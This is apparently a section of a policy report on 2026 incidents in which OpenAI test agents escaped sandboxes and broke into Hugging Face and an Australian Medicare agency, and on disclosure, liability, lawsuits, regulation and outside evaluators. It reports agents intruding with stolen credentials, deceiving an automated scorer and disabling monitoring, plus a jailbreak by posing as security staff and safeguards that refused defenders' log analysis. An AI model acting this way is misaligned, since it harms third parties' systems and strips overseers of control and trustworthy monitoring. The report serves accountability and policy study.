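Telling the owner is also different from telling the public. OpenAI lets organisations affected by its older incidents decide whether it may name them, and otherwise publishes a general account. This is reasonable, since an owner may need time to repair the flaw, and the general account still lets other companies check for the same problem. OpenAI's record on publishing is mixed. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company publicly discussed an incident involving a wiki only after Reuters had written about it. On 16 September, eight days before the public heard about Medicare, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports.

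### Safeguards that blocked the responders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its responders wanted AI agents to analyse the attack log from the July break-in, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

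The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face. With the model, they did work in hours that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face has not reported how much time it lost to the refusals.

For a test, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not know this, and guessed at the time that the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Reducing the safeguards was a legitimate way to measure the agents' abilities, but Hugging Face then had to investigate the attack with models whose safeguards were still in place.

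SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued from this that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face itself, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The GTG-1002 campaign supports Hugging Face's position. Its operators got Claude's help by pretending to be security professionals, so a model that trusted everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would also help attackers.

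A better solution is to verify defenders before an emergency. OpenAI had been doing this since February, so Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, may have overstated the problem when she said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the safeguards. But such a programme is of little use to a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday and has never applied. Providers could offer emergency access that lets a verified company analyse logs but not attack live systems. Until they do, Hugging Face's advice that companies have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines is sensible, at least for those that can afford the hardware.

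An operator can do more for the victims of its own agent than for the victims of an outside attacker's agent. It has the commands, the stolen files and the agent's reasoning, so it can give responders a timeline and a list of compromised credentials without asking a model to interpret an attack log. OpenAI could not do this for Hugging Face from 11 to 20 July because it did not yet know of its own role. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the break-in about four weeks before it offered the Australian agency a briefing and supporting evidence.

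## What the law and outside checks require

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 would have committed a crime under US law. But nobody can prosecute an agent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered or wanted the attack. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone is criminally liable. State attorneys general have mostly avoided the question by using consumer protection law, which does not require them to prove that anyone meant to break in.

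### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. Other provisions cover damage, and anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue.

Authorisation is the easier requirement to apply. Hugging Face never agreed to a test, and the agents used stolen credentials. The unprotected application at Modal is less clear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use an open part for a bad purpose. A developer could argue that this application was open to everyone. But the agents took it over, and leaving an application unprotected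 does not mean agreeing to that.

Intent is much harder to establish. Just Security explains that for most federal crimes, defendants must have known the facts that made their conduct criminal, but need not have known it was unlawful. OpenAI's published account does not suggest that anyone there knew agents were inside Hugging Face before 20 July. PYMNTS reports that judges are already applying the CFAA to disputes over AI agents. But Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) wrote in *AI Gone Rogue*, an August alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

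Cohen and colleagues nevertheless see a plausible case against a developer that switches off safeguards and leaves a capable agent with a network connection. They rely on a provision about recklessly causing damage, but it still requires the access that leads to the damage to be intentional. The provision fits well if a manager orders an agent to look around a competitor's server and the agent carelessly deletes a database. In July, by contrast, OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would access other people's systems at all.

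The precedents have the same weakness, since both involve defendants who meant to reach the machines they damaged. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges when the Morris worm, too, was an experiment that escaped the lab. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, badly, to keep its agents out of them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, a court let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche sent remotely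 and that damaged a car's system.

Above the Law, a legal news site, sides with OpenAI on criminal liability. It compares the evaluation to a crash test and argues that removing safeguards is standard practice when measuring cyber ability, that OpenAI did not tell the model to attack Hugging Face, and that OpenAI plainly intended to contain the model. This is a good defense against a charge of deliberate hacking but a weaker one against a charge of carelessness, since an industry's standard practice can itself be careless.

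A prosecutor would do better to look for evidence of what staff knew while the runs continued. Someone who keeps a run going after learning that its agents are entering outsiders' systems can hardly call the access unintended. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing third parties' resources. Which of the two happened matters greatly in criminal law, because staff who ignored the signs knew about the problem, while staff who missed them were at most negligent.

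Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more investigations, but an executive order cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

The requirement also causes problems outside hacking. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing, a form of market manipulation, is legal and does it at scale. No human acted knowingly, and negligence in failing to catch the error is not enough for a conviction. Australia's federal offence of accessing restricted data also requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the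 Computer Misuse Act 1990 and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

A new offence of this kind would be better than stretching the old one, because it would punish what the developer did wrong. But its drafters would have to define "release" carefully. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the July attack, so an offence limited to public products would not have covered it.

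### Negligence and other civil claims

A plaintiff who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss, but does not need to prove intent. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) lists the breached company, its workers, customers whose data the breach exposed, and shareholders as possible plaintiffs.

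In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. But Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, argues that existing consumer protection and product liability law can provide much of what is needed, and that private firms can act while Washington is deadlocked.

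Calo seems closer to the truth for internal agents. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes product liability as a duty of commercial sellers, and OpenAI was not selling its research prototype. The same work describes negligence law as a general duty to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Hugging Face suffered no physical injury, but it lost staff time and had to replace credentials and rebuild systems. US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. The CFAA does not help here either, because it bars civil suits under the Act over negligent software design.

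Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it used to be. After July 2026, no developer can credibly claim surprise that an agent with offensive skill, an impossible task and a way onto the internet broke into something. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, warns that opaque models make it hard to establish what a company could have foreseen, and that may be true of one particular action by an agent. A court will be more interested in what the developer did about the general risk of a break-in. Shumaker, in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*, expects plaintiffs and regulators to examine adversarial testing, limits on the agent's tools and approval steps for sensitive actions.

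California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. OpenAI has described the July attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description may help against a criminal charge but would not by itself defeat a negligence claim in California.

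Cohen and colleagues advise companies, before reducing any safeguards, to record the decision, the risk assessment, the containment they are relying on and the people who approved it. Such a record can rebut an accusation of recklessness, so a safety case also has legal value for the developer if someone actually did the checks. An approval that mentions an untested network connection would be strong evidence against the developer.

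When a contractor runs the test, a victim may struggle to find out whom to sue. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that several parties hold the records of such incidents and have different interests in how those records are read. ITPro names Irregular, the company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a victim sued over one of these incidents, the developer could blame the contractor's network and the contractor could blame the developer for supplying a model without safeguards, so the victim would need documents from both.

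### Investigations and lawsuits

US states acted before the federal government did. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter for a group of states, accusing the company of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was in fact secure or isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the group at 15 states, but wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. The states demanded that OpenAI stop all tests like those that led to the breach until it could show that it had them under control. On 21 August Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

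| Authority | What it has done | Main legal basis or power |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Subpoena, August 2026 | Deceptive trade practices |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several AI companies, confirmed in September | Power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Australian parliament | Public hearing with OpenAI, October | Power to question witnesses and publish documents |
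| Iowa, Nebraska and six other states | Lawsuits, October | Mostly harm to ChatGPT's users |
| California | Lawsuit, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as industry-wide. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but the FTC has not announced any findings against a developer. The FTC can act if a company's statements about its safeguards mislead the public, so developers' published promises about sandboxes and monitoring could matter as much as the break-ins.

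The eight states' lawsuits are mostly about ChatGPT's effects on children and other users, but Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, reports that they also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents. The Australian inquiry obtained an apology and a good deal of information about the Medicare break-in, but a parliamentary inquiry cannot fine a company or convict anyone.

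California's suit is the most important so far because it is mainly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over the company. In 2025 he signed a binding agreement on OpenAI's restructuring that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The suit names only OpenAI as a defendant, though Bonta told a conference in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

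The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested these allegations. The complaint says OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI says its responders found evidence themselves and contacted Hugging Face.

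The state's most widely noticed claim is that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. The complaint's introduction does not define losing control, so the term could cover a break-in at another company, or an agent that reached a website it should not have and did nothing there. OpenAI had earlier said it told more than 100 organisations about incidents, which is compatible with 80 cases if some involved several organisations. The number is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, but weak evidence of how much harm the other cases did.

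California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, some other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and says the company will keep working with the attorney general. Other developers had similar incidents, and OpenAI has published more about its own than the law required, but neither fact rebuts the claim that it gave investigators too little.

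California's unfair competition and public nuisance claims are more likely to succeed than a hacking charge would be, because neither requires proof that OpenAI wanted anyone's system attacked. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and a public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably endangers the community. For the nuisance claim, the state must persuade a judge that running careless experiments inside a company can be a nuisance to everyone who uses the internet, which would be a new use of nuisance law.

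Any fine could be small, since California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If 80 incidents were counted once each, the maximum would be about $200,000. Counting every customer who received a misleading promise would produce a much larger sum. The state is also asking for a court order on how OpenAI may test its models, which would probably affect the company's research more than a fine of either size. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains about. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, when the case was less than a week old.

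### Laws that apply before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use explicitly. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

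SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it kills or injures someone.

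Another kind of reportable incident comes closer to applying, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's July agents probably don't qualify, because they mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer. There is a stronger case for a later discovery. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether the law required OpenAI to report this depends on whether an agent deceived the company and how much the risk increased, and the developer makes that judgement first.

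New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. The shorter deadline will not help with incidents that fall below the reporting threshold.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The duties would therefore not apply to a prototype that a developer ran for months but never put on the market or into service.

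The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is broader. It treats offensive cyber capability and loss of control as systemic risks, and expects developers to assess a model throughout its life, including during development. Signatories promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The July attack would be a difficult case because OpenAI never marketed the prototype behind most of it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for a small share, is a product.

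| Law | Does it cover internal runs? | What must developers assess? | What must they report? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Risk from internal use and from release | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries on internal use | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
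| EU AI Act | Not research and testing before a model is on the market | Systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Partly, for models that developers intend to market | Systemic risk, including cyber offence | Serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | For companies that sign |

These laws mainly address the worst a model could do. None of them requires anyone to test the network before a particular run, prove that the targets' owners agreed, or have someone other than the person starting the run approve it. The reports go to public authorities, not to the owner of the system that the agent broke into. A legislator who wanted to prevent a repeat of July's events could do more by lowering the reporting threshold to any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whether or not it threatens a catastrophe, and by requiring prompt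 notice to the owner.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Voluntary checks cover more of the companies' internal operations than these laws do. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, committing to internal controls and independent outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and, if it had advertised its compliance, perhaps a claim for deceiving the public.

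OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in the same week as California's suit. Depending on the work, evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research studies whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
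- METR carries out one assessment of alignment and another of monitoring, both on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

This is serious access, and METR's work on monitoring could reveal the kind of failure that left agents unobserved in July. But none of the four is assigned to check whether a sandbox is closed, and the trouble at both OpenAI and Anthropic began with one that wasn't. According to Johnson, METR has also testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. An evaluator who studies only the monitor may miss an open network connection.

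Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

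The choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic drew criticism because the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses, a condition Accenture does not meet. A critical report could damage a partnership worth far more than the evaluation, and Accenture's managers would understand this without any threat from Anthropic.

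Anthropic concedes that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. OpenAI argues that deep access lets assessors find failures the company had not anticipated, and plans to work with several organisations instead of one. Using several evaluators helps because a problem is harder to hide when more people can see it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law gives those auditors duties and penalises them for hiding what they find, while AI evaluators are bound only by their contracts and concern for their reputations.

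Unpaid evaluators can face limits too. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review the summary and suggest edits before METR approved it. METR assessed whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess its alignment. It disclosed all this, so readers can judge the result accordingly. The contract for any embedded evaluation should guarantee the evaluator's right to disclose at least this much and to publish a list of what the company refused to show.

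### What is known about China

Chinese models show some of the same behavior. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites an assessment of technical papers from Chinese labs in 2026, which found their agents cheating on tasks and trying to break out of contained tests. There is no comparable public account of a Chinese developer's agent breaking into another organisation during a test. The lack of one is weak evidence that no such break-in has happened, because many Chinese labs withhold details of internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

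Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. The government could therefore learn of a break-in long before its victims abroad did, and those victims might never find out. The US has no general duty to disclose every such incident either. Outsiders know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents largely through voluntary reports, victims, journalists and investigations, and a Chinese lab would face much less pressure from journalists and investigations.

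China also controls what researchers may publish about newly found flaws, an immediate problem for anyone running an agent that finds them. Z.ai used to publish a list of vulnerabilities its model GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which it described as already public. It has since removed the list and says future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Homeland Security News Wire infers that the government may prevent labs from disclosing information they want to share. The change is consistent with that, but Z.ai could also have acted out of caution. Either way, a foreign software maker whose product is on such a list now depends on Chinese authorities for the warning.
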